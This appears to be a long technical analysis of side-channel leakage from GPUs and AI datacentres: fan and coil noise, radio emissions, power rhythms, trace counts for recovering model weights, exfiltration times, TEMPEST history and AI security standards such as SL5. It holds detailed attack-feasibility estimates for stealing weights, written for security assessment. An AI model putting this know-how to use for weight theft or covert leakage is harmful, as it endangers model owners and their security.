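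The reported frequencies are doubtful too. The paper shows tones at 35, 58 and 70 kHz for one network and gives the sampling rate as 187,500 samples per second. In the published code, that figure is the converter's clock speed, and a converter of this type needs six or seven clock ticks for each sample. The true rate may have been nearer 30,000 samples per second. If so, the tones were either audible sounds or ultrasound that the slow sampling had shifted to the wrong frequency. The networks could still be told apart, but the recordings wouldn't establish that graphics cards leak information through ultrasound.

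The experiment is therefore evidence that some information about a network's architecture leaks to about a metre from an open case. Choosing from a list of known networks is much easier than reconstructing unfamiliar ones, as ModelSpy does. A brief search found no acoustic experiment on a datacentre card or a language model, so the argument that these leak too is still based on analogy.

### A neighbour's load from fan noise

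The datacentre evidence concerns fans. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies a malicious tenant who wants to overload a shared power supply, as in the experiments with ripple on the building's wiring. Operators often sell more power than they can deliver, because tenants rarely reach their peak use at the same time. In the paper's example, four tenants had contracts for a total of 15.6 kW in a space with 13 kW of capacity. An attack succeeds if the attacker's extra load keeps the total load above capacity for at least five minutes.

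The attacker puts microphones on their own servers or racks. The air conditioner is often much louder than the servers, but its noise is lower in pitch, so a filter that keeps only the higher frequencies removes most of it. The total of what remains is still a poor guide to the neighbours' power use, since a small server nearby can drown out a large one further away. The software therefore treats the noise energy at each microphone as a sum:

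energy at microphone m = aₘ₁x₁ + aₘ₂x₂ + aₘ₃x₃ + …

Each x is the noise energy of a group of racks, which changes over time, and each a is the share of that energy that reaches the microphone. The attacker doesn't know these values, but they can't be negative, and the software searches for values that reproduce the recordings with few active sources. It doesn't need a model of how sound travels through the room. The attacker launches the attack once most of the sources have stayed loud for a while.

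In experiments in a real datacentre and longer simulations, this method caught 54% of the opportunities, and 48% of the attacks it triggered were well timed. The method does much better than guessing because opportunities are rare, with two in 12 hours in the paper's example. It is about as accurate as an earlier method that used temperature sensors, which can take more than a minute to register heat from distant servers.

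The result is less useful to a competitor who wants to follow a neighbour's work. The method looks for periods of high load but doesn't measure the load in kilowatts. One set of microphones covers a few metres, and the servers ran ordinary work such as web services. The 13 kW in the example is about a tenth of what a single GB300 rack uses. However, the racks of a training cluster start and stop together, which should make their combined fan noise easier to interpret than that of unrelated tenants.

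*Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) estimated power use from Islam and colleagues' published sound recordings. The accompanying power readings for the datacentre are 20 seconds apart, so they can't show whether the sound also reveals faster changes in power use.

### A regulator's tone in a data hall

The published experiments don't include the sound levels needed to work out whether a microphone could detect one regulator in a data hall, so the figures here are assumptions. Sound levels are in decibels relative to roughly the quietest audible sound. Suppose a regulator makes a tone of 30 dB at 1 metre, about the level of a whisper, in an air-cooled hall with 85 dB of noise. If the noise is spread evenly over 20 kHz, each 1 Hz band contains 85 − 43 = 42 dB. The tone is then 12 dB weaker than the noise in a 1 Hz band at 1 metre. It falls by 20 dB between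 1 and 10 metres, which leaves it 32 dB weaker than the noise.

A longer recording lets the listener use a narrower band, which contains less noise. If S is the power of the tone, N the noise power per hertz and T the recording time in seconds, a perfectly steady tone has ten times the power of the noise in its band when:

T = 10 × N / S

Real regulator tones probably wander as the load changes. If the tone wanders over a band B hertz wide, the listener can only measure whether that band contains slightly more energy than it should. For the excess to reach five times its random error, the time needed is roughly:

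T = 25 × B × (N / S)²

The table uses a band of 10 Hz and adds a liquid-cooled hall with an assumed noise level of 65 dB.

| Hall | Distance | Steady tone | Wandering tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air-cooled, 85 dB | 1 m | 2.6 minutes | 17 hours |
| Air-cooled, 85 dB | 10 m | 4.4 hours | 20 years |
| Liquid-cooled, 65 dB | 1 m | 1.6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Liquid-cooled, 65 dB | 10 m | 2.6 minutes | 17 hours |

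These are the times needed to detect that the tone exists. To follow changes in the load, the listener would have to detect the tone again within each change, or average over many identical training steps. The longest times are also optimistic, because no hall's background noise stays constant enough to measure such a tiny excess.

Other assumptions may overstate the task's difficulty. Fan noise is usually weaker at high frequencies than it would be if spread evenly across the spectrum, echoes make sound fade more slowly than it would outdoors, and a dish or microphone array can favour sound from one direction. A sensor attached to the rack's frame or a coolant pipe could pick up vibration directly, though fans and pumps also make those parts vibrate.

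### What liquid cooling changes

Liquid cooling removes the fan noise that Islam and colleagues used, which is also much of the noise that hides coil whine. In this example, cutting the noise by 20 dB lets a listener detect the same tone from ten times as far away in the same amount of time.

In a GB300 rack, the remaining fans cool parts that draw only 18 of the rack's 136 kW, so their noise should reveal less about the GPUs. The Rubin trays have no fans, but the hall still needs pumps. If a pump speeds up as the water gets warmer, its sound would reveal the combined load of the racks it serves, but a pump that holds a constant pressure would reveal little. The cold plates and the pads beneath them may also damp the vibration of the components they touch.

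Even a quiet rack would contain 72 GPUs, each with regulators that whine at similar frequencies. As with radio signals, a shared training job should make the rhythm of their combined sound easier to detect but any single GPU harder to pick out. Running useless work during pauses in the job would weaken this rhythm, but a battery beside the rack would not, because it doesn't steady the current in the GPUs' own regulators.

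## What calculation predicts when one card becomes thousands

Large clusters are said both to hide leakage and to amplify it, and simple statistics support each claim for a different kind of leakage. A single chip's signal is hard to pick out among thousands, but thousands of chips doing the same thing are easier to detect than one. Because there are no published measurements of a full rack, this section calculates its figures from single-card experiments, and some of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

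### Rhythms that add up

Suppose the power draw of each GPU rises and falls by an amount a with every training step, and also varies at random by an amount b. When N GPUs work in step, the regular parts add up to N × a. The random parts partly cancel, because some GPUs are above their average while others are below it, so their total grows only to √N × b. The ratio of rhythm to noise is then:

(N × a) / (√N × b) = √N × a/b

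A 10-watt rhythm in one GPU's power draw is hard to see under 100 watts of random variation, a ratio of 0.1. For 72 such GPUs the ratio is 0.85, and for 10,000 it is 10, which makes the rhythm obvious on a graph. If most of the noise comes from the meter rather than the GPUs, the noise doesn't grow as GPUs are added, and the ratio rises in proportion to their number.

This growth stops if the GPUs' random variations are partly shared, for instance because they all respond to the same change in demand. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two GPUs, the ratio never exceeds ten times that of a single GPU, however many GPUs are added.

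Timing is the other limit. If the GPUs' start times vary with a standard deviation of σ seconds, a rhythm at frequency f keeps this fraction of its combined strength:

exp(−2π²f²σ²)

The operator of the GB200 cluster reported offsets of milliseconds between racks. With σ at 5 milliseconds, a 1 Hz rhythm keeps almost all of its strength, a 10 Hz rhythm keeps 95%, and a 100 Hz rhythm keeps less than 1%. Workload leakage therefore grows with the size of the cluster, but architecture leakage mostly doesn't, because a layer that lasts about a millisecond produces a pattern far above 100 Hz. Within one rack, fast links may keep the GPUs synchronized closely enough for the patterns of individual layers to add up too. If the offsets were 50 microseconds, a 1 kHz pattern would keep 95% of its strength.

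Adding GPUs strengthens the signal at an antenna less than it strengthens the signal at a power meter. Each GPU generates its own radio carrier, and the carriers aren't in phase, so their powers add rather than their field strengths. Going from one GPU to 72 therefore raises the received power by 19 dB. In the far field, a listener limited by receiver noise could detect the GPUs' shared rhythm from about 8.5 times as far away as with one GPU, provided the rack's metal doesn't block any of the signal.

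Adding more racks helps even less, because most of them are far from the antenna. If the racks are evenly spaced across a floor, the number at a given distance increases in proportion to the distance, but the power received from each falls with the square of the distance. The racks between 20 and 40 metres away therefore contribute only as much power as those between 10 and 20 metres away. A meter on the building's power feed avoids this problem because every rack's current passes through it.

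### The cost of finding one weight

A weight is harder to find in a 72-GPU rack than on a single card. Unless the rack holds more than one copy of the model, only one GPU processes that weight at a time, and the activity of the other 71 is noise.

The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, covers the number of traces that correlation analysis needs, and its rule of thumb is easy to derive. With n traces, a small correlation has a random error of about 1/√n. The listener compares the right candidate with a wrong one, and the difference between two such estimates has an error of √(2/n). For the right candidate to beat a given wrong one 9,999 times out of 10,000, its correlation ρ must be 3.72 times that error. This gives:

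n = 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28 / ρ²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes 2,800 traces, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 280,000. Ranking the correct value of a language model's weight above all 5,105 wrong candidates with the same confidence takes about twice as many traces. The formula also assumes that wrong candidates are uncorrelated with the signal, which often isn't true.

When the signal is weak, ρ² is roughly the power of the weight-dependent part of the signal divided by the total noise power. If each of the 71 neighbours adds as much noise as the original recording contained, the noise power rises 72-fold and ρ² falls to 1/72 of its value, so the listener needs 72 times as many traces.

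Horvath and colleagues recorded 2 million traces 1 metre from an RTX 4090, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.004. Multiplying the trace count by 72 gives 144 million. At 50 milliseconds each, recording them would take 83 days, compared with 28 hours for the single card. At the faster rate of 50 passes a second, it would take 33 days.

This estimate assumes that the attacker knows every input, knows seven of the eight weights in each stored result, and can record for 83 days while the weights stay the same. It also assumes that a datacentre GPU leaks as strongly as the consumer card, despite its different packaging. The starting figure of 2 million traces is also optimistic, since only one of the three weights in the experiment reached key rank 0.

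The assumption that most needs measuring is the amount of noise each neighbour adds. If r is that noise as a fraction of the noise in the single-card recording, then:

traces = 2 million × (1 + 71r)

r is likely to differ from 1, and could be higher or lower. In the experiment, every trace recorded the same program, so the large rises and falls that come with each layer looked alike in all of them and didn't count as noise. When a neighbouring card runs a different job, its rises and falls appear in different places in each trace. They are much larger than the variation caused by data, so they could push r well above 1.

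However, r would be well below 1 if most of the original noise came from the receiver or the room. It would also be low if the neighbours' clocks ran at other frequencies, because the receiver picked up only a 2 MHz band. GPUs set to the same speed probably differ by only about 0.1 MHz, so this would lower r only where their speeds vary with the load. Even then, their signals may not be well separated in frequency. When Horvath and colleagues increased the batch from 32 inputs to 128, the RTX 4090's clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz according to monitoring software, but the card still radiated at the lower frequency and hardly at all at the higher one.

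### Distance and directional antennas

In the far field, moving an antenna from 1 to 10 metres cuts the received power by a factor of 100. If the noise comes from the receiver, the number of traces needed rises by the same factor. But noise from neighbouring GPUs also weakens with distance, so the factor of 100 for distance and the factor of 72 for neighbours don't simply multiply to 7,200.

If u is the share of the original noise that came from outside the card and d is the distance in metres, the number of traces rises by this factor:

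u × d² + (1 − u) + 71r

The calculation assumes all the GPUs are equally far from the antenna. The table gives some combinations, starting from 2 million traces and allowing 50 milliseconds per trace.

| Situation | Factor | Traces | Recording time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One GPU at 1 m | 1 | 2 million | 28 hours |
| 72 GPUs at 1 m, r = 0.1 | 8.1 | 16 million | 9 days |
| 72 GPUs at 1 m, r = 1 | 72 | 144 million | 83 days |
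| 72 GPUs at 1 m, r = 10 | 711 | 1.4 billion | 2.3 years |
| One GPU at 10 m, all noise from outside | 100 | 200 million | 116 days |
| 72 GPUs at 10 m, u = 0.5, r = 0.5 | 86 | 172 million | 100 days |
| The same with 20 dB more antenna gain | 36.5 | 73 million | 42 days |

The 20 dB of extra gain in the last row offsets the loss of signal over distance, relative to receiver noise, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the other GPUs in the rack, because a practical antenna can't separate one GPU from another. At 2,565 MHz, a dish 1 metre wide has a beam about 8 degrees across. At 10 metres, the beam covers a patch about 1.4 metres wide, enough to take in a whole rack and part of its neighbours. Separating GPUs 15 centimetres apart at that distance would require a dish nearly 10 metres wide.

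A listener could combine recordings from several small antennas to cancel some of the unwanted signals. To cancel 71 neighbours completely, the listener would need about 72 antennas and knowledge of how each GPU's signal reaches each antenna. Moving closer is simpler. An antenna a few centimetres from one tray receives that tray far more strongly than its neighbours, which therefore have a much lower r.

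The figures for 10 metres are rough because the measurement at 1 metre may have been in the near field. They also leave out the metal enclosure of a datacentre server. If the enclosure weakened the signal by another 20 dB and the noise came from the receiver, the number of traces needed would rise from 2 million to 200 million, even without moving the antenna.

### Copied and divided models

The estimate of 144 million traces assumes that the neighbours' work is unrelated to the target's. In a real datacentre the two are often related, because large services run many copies of a model and a large model may be divided among several GPUs.

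If each of the 72 GPUs holds a copy of the model, they all process the weight the attacker wants. An attacker who knows the inputs to only one copy needs 72 times as many traces as for a single GPU. One who knows the inputs to k copies can add up their predicted signals, as *Kraken* did for 16 registers, and needs only 72/k times as many. An attacker who knows all 72 inputs therefore needs no more traces than for a single GPU. Whether the copies run in step makes little difference, because copies that run at different times provide 72 separate traces in the time one GPU provides one. Copying a model therefore protects its weights only if most of the inputs come from people other than the attacker.

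Tensor parallelism divides a model so that each GPU holds a slice of every matrix. The GPUs all multiply the same inputs by different weights at the same time, so their signals vary together and don't behave like independent noise.

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a small scale by simulating an array of arithmetic units that all receive the same 8-bit input but hold different 8-bit weights. They assumed measurements free of electrical noise. With about 15 units working at once, wrong candidates began to score higher than the right one. They then built the array on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and recorded 100,000 traces of its total power. The attack on this hardware failed with just eight units.

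In the simulation, the right candidate's correlation levelled off at about 0.39 to 0.53, depending on which multiplication the attacker targeted. That is higher than the 1/√15, or 0.26, expected if 15 units contributed independent signals of equal strength. The right candidate still failed because some wrong candidates scored higher, as they happened to match the combined activity of the other units better. In this noise-free simulation, more traces would only have measured the wrong ranking more precisely.

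*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) describes another simulated accelerator, in which random noise hid the right weight but collecting more traces improved the chance of finding it. Nagpal (2024), in lecture slides also called *Power Analysis Attacks*, notes that averaging repeated runs removes only electrical or random noise. If a neighbouring GPU holds another slice of the same model, it adds the same signal each time an input is repeated, so averaging doesn't remove it. Against a divided model, an attacker would do better to record many different inputs than to repeat each one 500 times, as the 1-metre experiment did.

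Brosch and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a local probe once more than a few units work in parallel. In their measurements, the probe would have to isolate four units or fewer. By this standard, an antenna that receives a whole rack would fail, as would one that receives a whole RTX 4090, which performs thousands of multiplications at once. Yet Horvath and colleagues found low key ranks for three weights while receiving a whole RTX 4090.

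The number format may explain part of the difference. The FPGA added integers in 32-bit registers, where a change of sign flips many bits at once, often in several units that share an input. Llama 3.2 1B used floating-point numbers, in which a change of sign flips one bit and the remaining digits look more random, so signals from different weights should overlap less. Alternatively, the key ranks of 4 and 11 on the RTX 4090 may be early signs of the effect Brosch and colleagues describe. If so, more traces wouldn't bring those weights to rank 0, and we couldn't reliably extrapolate from the figure of 2 million. Horvath and colleagues expect better results with more traces, but they haven't published a longer recording.

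An attacker can reduce this kind of interference by recovering some weights and including them in the next prediction. Brosch and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovered the weights of a 3 × 3 array by running several analyses in sequence. This approach needs a starting point, such as one weight that stands out clearly, and in a rack the attacker would have to remove an enormous number of contributions.

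Models can also be split by layer, with each GPU running its own group of layers. These GPUs usually work on different requests at any given moment, so their signals act more like independent noise. However, an attacker could start by targeting just the GPU that holds the first layers.

### Training and inference as targets

The rhythm of a training run makes it easier to detect than inference, but its weights are much harder to recover. One reason is that the weights change after every step, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect of any one set of values. Cryptographers deliberately use a similar effect as a defense. In another lecture, Nagpal (2024) describes a system that uses each secret key for only two encryptions, one for the data and one to create the next key, so the attacker never collects enough traces of any one key.

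Suppose a GPU processes 100 small batches before each update. The attacker then gets 100 traces with one set of weights, far short of the 2 million needed. That count overstates the protection, because most weights barely change in one step and GPUs often multiply with rounded weights while keeping a more precise copy for the updates. In the 16-bit format that Llama uses, the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that moves steadily by 0.00001 per step keeps the same rounded value for about 12 steps, which gives the attacker 1,200 traces. A weight that moves back and forth might keep it for about 150 steps, which gives 15,000 traces. That is still too few by a factor of more than 100, even without noise from neighbours.

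Not knowing the inputs is probably the bigger obstacle, because correlation analysis requires them. Training data is usually private and shuffled, so even someone who knew that it included a particular web page wouldn't know when the GPU was processing that page. The tests that developers run during training may be an exception, because they often use public questions and keep the weights fixed, but such a test might last minutes or hours, not months.

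If the attacker knew the inputs, one training pass could reveal more about the weights than one short reply to a user would, because every weight multiplies a number for every token in the batch, and training batches can contain millions of tokens.

During inference, the weights stay fixed and customers supply text, but each customer controls only part of what the server processes. If the 2 million traces came from batches of 32 identical inputs, like those in Horvath and colleagues' leakage tests, an attacker who controls one slot in 32 would get as little as 1/32 of the signal's amplitude. The attacker could then need 32², or about 1,000, times as many traces. Recording those 2 billion traces would take more than three years, even with no other GPUs nearby.

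Routing also makes the task harder. If a service spreads requests evenly over 1,000 copies of a model, only one prompt in 1,000 reaches the GPU next to the antenna, so collecting 2 million useful traces would require 2 billion prompts. The server may also store its results for text it has seen before, and then repeating a prompt wouldn't repeat the computation. A rogue employee who can send requests directly to one machine avoids these problems, but may also have easier ways to copy the weights.

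A thief who wants a model's weights loses little by waiting until training ends, because the finished model normally goes into service soon afterward. Training runs are a more natural target for someone who wants to know how large the cluster is and how often it stops.

### Legal emission limits and receiver sensitivity

Computing equipment has to meet limits on radio emissions, but those limits exist to protect radio and television reception. The test doesn't measure whether an emission carries information, so equipment that passes may still emit signals that an eavesdropper can pick up.

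CISPR 32, an international standard for computers and multimedia equipment, has a Class A for equipment used outside homes. At 200 MHz, its limit is a field of 40 dBµV/m at a distance of 10 metres, or 40 dB above one microvolt per metre, which is 100 microvolts per metre. To compare this with a receiver's noise, the field has to be converted into power:

- A field of 100 microvolts per metre carries 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ watts through each square metre.
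- At 200 MHz, an antenna with no directional gain collects the power from about 0.18 square metres, which gives 4.8 × 10⁻¹² watts, or −83 dBm.
- The test uses a bandwidth of 120 kHz. Thermal noise in that band is −123 dBm, and a good receiver adds about 5 dB, for a total of −118 dBm.

At 10 metres, an emission exactly at the limit is therefore 35 dB stronger than the receiver's noise. In open country, it would fall to the noise level at about 560 metres. Walls and other electronics would shorten this distance considerably, while a directional antenna or a narrower filter would lengthen it.

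The margin is smaller at the RTX 4090's core clock frequency, where the Class A limit is an average of 56 dBµV/m at 3 metres, in a bandwidth of 1 MHz. By the same calculation, an emission at the limit reaches −89 dBm, about 20 dB above the noise of a good receiver. Equipment can therefore pass the test and still be easy to detect across a room. Its emissions could be 20 dB below the limit and remain detectable at 3 metres.

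An emission reveals what a machine is doing only if the workload or its data modulates it. A strong emission from a clock that never responds to the workload would reveal only that the machine is on. If a workload changes a carrier's amplitude by 10%, each sideband is 26 dB weaker than the carrier. With the carrier at the 200 MHz limit, the sidebands are still 9 dB above the noise at 10 metres, so a listener could follow the workload. If the data changes the amplitude by only 0.1%, each sideband is 66 dB below the carrier and 31 dB below the noise. The listener would have to average about 1,300 identical runs just to make the sideband as strong as the noise.

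The test also covers one product at a time. Hundreds of compliant racks in a hall can together produce a stronger field than any one of them alone, though a distant rack adds little.

### How long it takes to leak a secret

Secrets differ enormously in size, so at a given rate some would take far longer than others to leak out of a building. The table gives times calculated at 133 bits a second, the rate that Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) achieved with MagWhisper's deliberate transmissions in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*. The calculation leaves out error correction.

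| Secret | Size | Time at 133 bits a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 2 seconds |
| Reply of 500 tokens | about 8,500 bits | 1 minute |
| Low-rank adapter for one matrix, with 32,768 16-bit weights | 524,288 bits | 66 minutes |
| Model with a billion 16-bit weights | 16 billion bits | 3.8 years |
| Terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | 1,900 years |

Running the software on 1,000 GPUs wouldn't necessarily make it 1,000 times faster, because their transmissions would interfere unless each had its own frequency.

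These times apply to one deliberate transmitter and aren't a physical limit on accidental leakage. A radio channel's maximum information rate, in bits a second, is its bandwidth in hertz multiplied by log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio). If all the data-dependent parts of a GPU's emissions together had 1% of the noise power in a 2 MHz band, the limit would be about 29,000 bits a second, enough for a terabyte in nine years. But a processor doesn't encode its data for a distant listener. Its signals overlap and the same weights appear repeatedly, so much of the received information would be repetition.

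*One for all* (Mangard, Oswald and Standaert, 2011) found that, in the standard scenario it defined, the information in a trace is as good a measure of a device's weakness as the number of traces an attack needs. In the RTX 4090 experiment, the correlation was 0.004, so each trace holds about a hundred-thousandth of a bit of information about any one weight. Choosing one of 5,106 candidates takes 12.3 bits, so even a perfect analysis of that signal would need more than a million traces.

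A slow leak is enough to reveal a 256-bit key, and a thief who has already copied a terabyte of encrypted weights needs only that key to read them.

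## What governments and AI security standards say about emanations

Governments have dealt with compromising emanations since the Second World War and know far more about them than they have published. In their documents, officials describe what they found and what they decided to do about it, but usually leave out the measurements an outsider would need to check whether the same applies to a GPU. The most detailed AI security standard relies on these documents and cites none of the experiments on accelerators.

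### The declassified history

The best-known public account of emanations is *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, an article that the US National Security Agency (NSA) printed in an internal journal in 1972 and partly released in 2007. *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), summarises its opening. During World War II, Bell Labs made encryption machines for the US Army and Navy. An engineer testing one of them noticed that a distant oscilloscope reacted to it, and found that he could read the message from the oscilloscope's screen.

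According to the history website Crypto Museum, five relays represented each character, and each gave off a burst of radio energy when it switched. The relays didn't all switch at the same instant, so a listener could tell them apart and work out the character. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the machine had to handle the plain text before encrypting it.

The Army's Signal Corps wanted proof, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment in New York, across the street from one of the Corps' cipher centres, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

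Bell then proposed shielding the machine, filtering its cables, and masking its signals with other signals. It built a version with shielding and filters, but the modifications almost completely enclosed the machine, which made it hard to cool and maintain. The Signal Corps rejected that version and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. If the machine stood in the middle, the edge of the zone was 50 feet away, closer than the spot where Bell had read the messages.

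The NSA's article gives the range of such emissions as half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. These distances are of little use for estimating how far an accelerator's emissions travel, because the wartime machine handled one character at a time with electromechanical relays, whereas a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once with far smaller currents. The longer range along wires is more relevant, since a training cluster's slow power swings also travel well through cables.

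In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed, in a way outsiders could test, that an ordinary television set with a little extra equipment could display the text from a computer screen some distance away. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* gives a range of up to one kilometre for reading displays with a directional antenna. Screens of that time were unusually easy targets because they redrew the same picture dozens of times a second. At 50 redraws a second, averaging one second of signal improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 17 dB. The listener also knows the order in which the screen draws its dots and doesn't have to guess any inputs.

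Jaikaran and Benson list later public experiments that recovered keystrokes from keyboards (2009) and pictures from LCD televisions (2013) and video cables (2020). These experiments confirm that the threat in the declassified papers was real and that it persisted after modern electronics replaced relays. But keyboards and displays handle information in a simple, fixed order, so they are poor models for a datacentre.

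### Red and black, zones and equipment levels

Government installations divide equipment into red, which handles secrets in readable form, and black, which handles only encrypted or unclassified information. A signal from a red cable can leak into a black one, such as a telephone line, which then carries it out of the building. Installers therefore keep red and black equipment apart and filter the connections between them. The NSA (2000) has publicly released a copy of the US guidance, which dates from 1995.

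The second method is to choose equipment according to how close an eavesdropper can get. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, isn't public, but manufacturers describe its three levels. According to AG Neovo's *What Is TEMPEST?*, Level A assumes an eavesdropper within about 1 metre, Level B one about 20 metres away and Level C one more than 100 metres away. The trade publication Test & Measurement Tips describes Level C as protection at 100 metres of open space or a comparable distance through obstacles, so walls can replace some of the distance.

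If the limits followed the far-field rule, Level A equipment would have to be 26 dB quieter than Level B, and Level B 14 dB quieter than Level C. The real differences may not match, partly because an eavesdropper 1 metre away is often in the near field.

Germany publishes its requirements. The table gives the distance beyond which each class of device is acceptable, starting with the class that emits least. It is based on *Availability of shielded devices* from the BSI, Germany's information security agency.

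| Class of device | Distance for SECRET information | Distance for CONFIDENTIAL information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level A | 8 m | not needed |
| Zone 1 | 20 m | 8 m |
| Zone 2 | 100 m | 20 m |
| Zone 3 | 1 km | 100 m |

Distance can therefore replace expensive equipment. A datacentre with 100 metres of guarded land on every side would weaken ModelSpy's signal by about 24 dB compared with its strength at 6 metres, where the attack still worked, without counting the walls. At 20 metres, the loss would be only about 10 dB, which a better antenna could make up. But zoning relies on keeping the eavesdropper outside, and in a shared datacentre a neighbouring tenant may be a few metres away.

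Outsiders can read the categories but mostly not the limits on how strong an emission may be at each frequency. Jaikaran and Benson report that the US technical specifications aren't public. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, classifies its detailed standards as CONFIDENTIAL and gives them only to authorised personnel.

This secrecy also affects customers. A paper from the Council of the EU notes that buyers of TEMPEST products often lack the knowledge or facilities to test them, so they have to rely on the manufacturer's word or a certificate from a national authority. A private AI company would have the same problem, and might not have a national authority to ask. It could use public guidance such as ITU's *Test methods and guide against information leaks through unintentional electromagnetic emissions* (2011), a recommendation from the UN's telecommunications agency that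 covers tests of radiated and cable-borne leakage.

### The 2026 request to the Government Accountability Office

On 4 March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate the threat. The letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026), asks the GAO to review:

- how large the threat is to the government, companies and the public;
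- how well the government protects its own information;
- what else it could safely make public;
- what it would cost manufacturers to add protection to consumer electronics;
- which policies might help, including a legal duty to add such protection.

Wyden and Brown argue that the government has protected itself while leaving the public "vulnerable and in the dark". Their letter is mainly about phones and computers. It covers AI datacentres only by implication, where they warn that adversaries could steal strategically important technology from US companies.

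The GAO last reviewed the subject in 1986. Its report, *DOD Tempest Protection*, found that countermeasures were very costly and called for better evaluations of where the military needed them. The Defense Department clarified its policies in response. According to Jaikaran and Benson, the unclassified report doesn't appear to have assessed whether the protections worked.

Jacobs's *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers* refers to the GAO's forthcoming study, but the lawmakers' letter only requests one. No GAO report in response had been found by early October 2026.

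The Congressional Research Service memo that Wyden and Brown released with the letter is more cautious than they are. In it, Jaikaran and Benson write that equipment for detecting emanations is easy to obtain, but it is less clear how much skill an attack takes and how well laboratory results carry over to real conditions. They found no uniform federal policy against the threat and no federal law that deals with it comprehensively in consumer goods.

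The memo is more reassuring about datacentres. It says cloud computing offers some protection as a side benefit, because many machines run at once and mask each other's emanations, and because datacentres are distant and physically hardened. It gives no measurements to support this. Masking probably protects individual weights when neighbouring machines do unrelated work, but it doesn't hide the power rhythm of a training run. Most physical hardening is meant to stop intruders, and fences and locked doors don't block radio waves.

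The memo also suggests encryption, so that anything an eavesdropper picks up is unreadable. This works for stored weights and network traffic, but an ordinary GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them. Homomorphic encryption would let the GPU compute on encrypted data, but it requires more computation, as noted in the memo.

### What AI security guidance requires

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the idea of Security Level 5 (SL5). It defines five levels of protection and assesses which attackers could use which methods. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups side-channel attacks, "including through leaked emanations", with wiretaps and digital access to isolated networks, and puts direct physical access to a machine in a separate group. The list shows that specialists in AI security take the threat seriously,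 but not what an attacker could recover from an accelerator.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that makes the first attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, developed it with security staff from AI companies, datacentre operators and former government officials. The task force considers an attacker whose operation is comparable to 1,000 people, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of published research. It expects such an attacker to use side-channel attacks, among other methods.

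The standard calls for areas known as Red Zones around all systems with network access to protected models or secrets. These areas need:

- radio shielding that keeps signals from leaving;
- dedicated power conditioning against analysis of the power line;
- walls, floors and ceilings that block sound;
- wired equipment only, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

The machines that hold the most sensitive models also need racks that meet an NSA specification for radio-shielded enclosures. Under the standard, designers should build the TEMPEST protections into the facility from the start as far as practicable. A June 2026 update left this passage unchanged.

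These are the strictest emanation requirements in any of the AI guidance, but the evidence for them is thin. For the Red Zones, the standard cites a 1992 US test standard and a clause from defence procurement rules. Its reference list includes no measurements of an accelerator and none of the published experiments that recovered weights or network layers. It extends government rules for classified information to model weights, and those rules are presumably based on real experience with other equipment.

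The choice of test standard is also odd, because Thiergart and colleagues cite the 1992 document as the basis for protecting a building, but it is a laboratory standard for testing equipment. Manufacturers have to meet it before the NSA certifies their products. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *TEMPEST standards and guides* (2024) distinguishes standards for testing equipment from those for assessing zones and for installation. The US government has a separate instruction called "TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities", which ATO Pathways' *TEMPEST Countermeasures* lists as a relevant policy, but the SL5 standard doesn't cite it.

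The power requirement is vague. Thiergart and colleagues write that power conditioning "prevents power-line analysis", but they don't give a frequency range. A radio-frequency filter would barely reduce power swings that repeat every second during training, so an operator could install one, meet the requirement as written and still reveal when it trains a model.

The standard also uses the terms red and black differently from traditional installation rules. Its Black Zones are areas with no network path to protected information, and they may be in the same building as a Red Zone. A signal could still cross between the zones through the air or a shared power supply, and preventing this depends heavily on how strong the shielding and power conditioning are.

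Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should count as, how to isolate shared power and cooling, or whether racks need the full NSA shielding or something weaker. They also ask whether private certification means much. Under the draft, a company's own security chief approves the facility, and because the emission limits are mostly secret, that person may not know what the shielding has to achieve.

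RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models. According to RAND's summary, the design relies on strict separation between parts of the system, data diodes (links that carry data in one direction only) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. These protections control what travels over intended connections, so a side channel bypasses them. The design also restricts physical access, which would at least make it harder to bring an antenna close to the machines. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response, and considers them possible with existing technology.

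The US standards agency NIST released a draft on AI datacentre security, SP 800-239, at about the same time. A summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), lists threats including supply-chain attacks, insiders, other tenants, tampered firmware and weaknesses in accelerators, but not emanations. The draft leaves the building and the control systems for power and cooling to a related initiative. Most protection against emanations falls within those areas, so any NIST advice on emanations is more likely to come from that initiative. The draft is voluntary for companies, although government contracts have incorporated earlier NIST guidance. NIST accepted comments until 25 September 2026.

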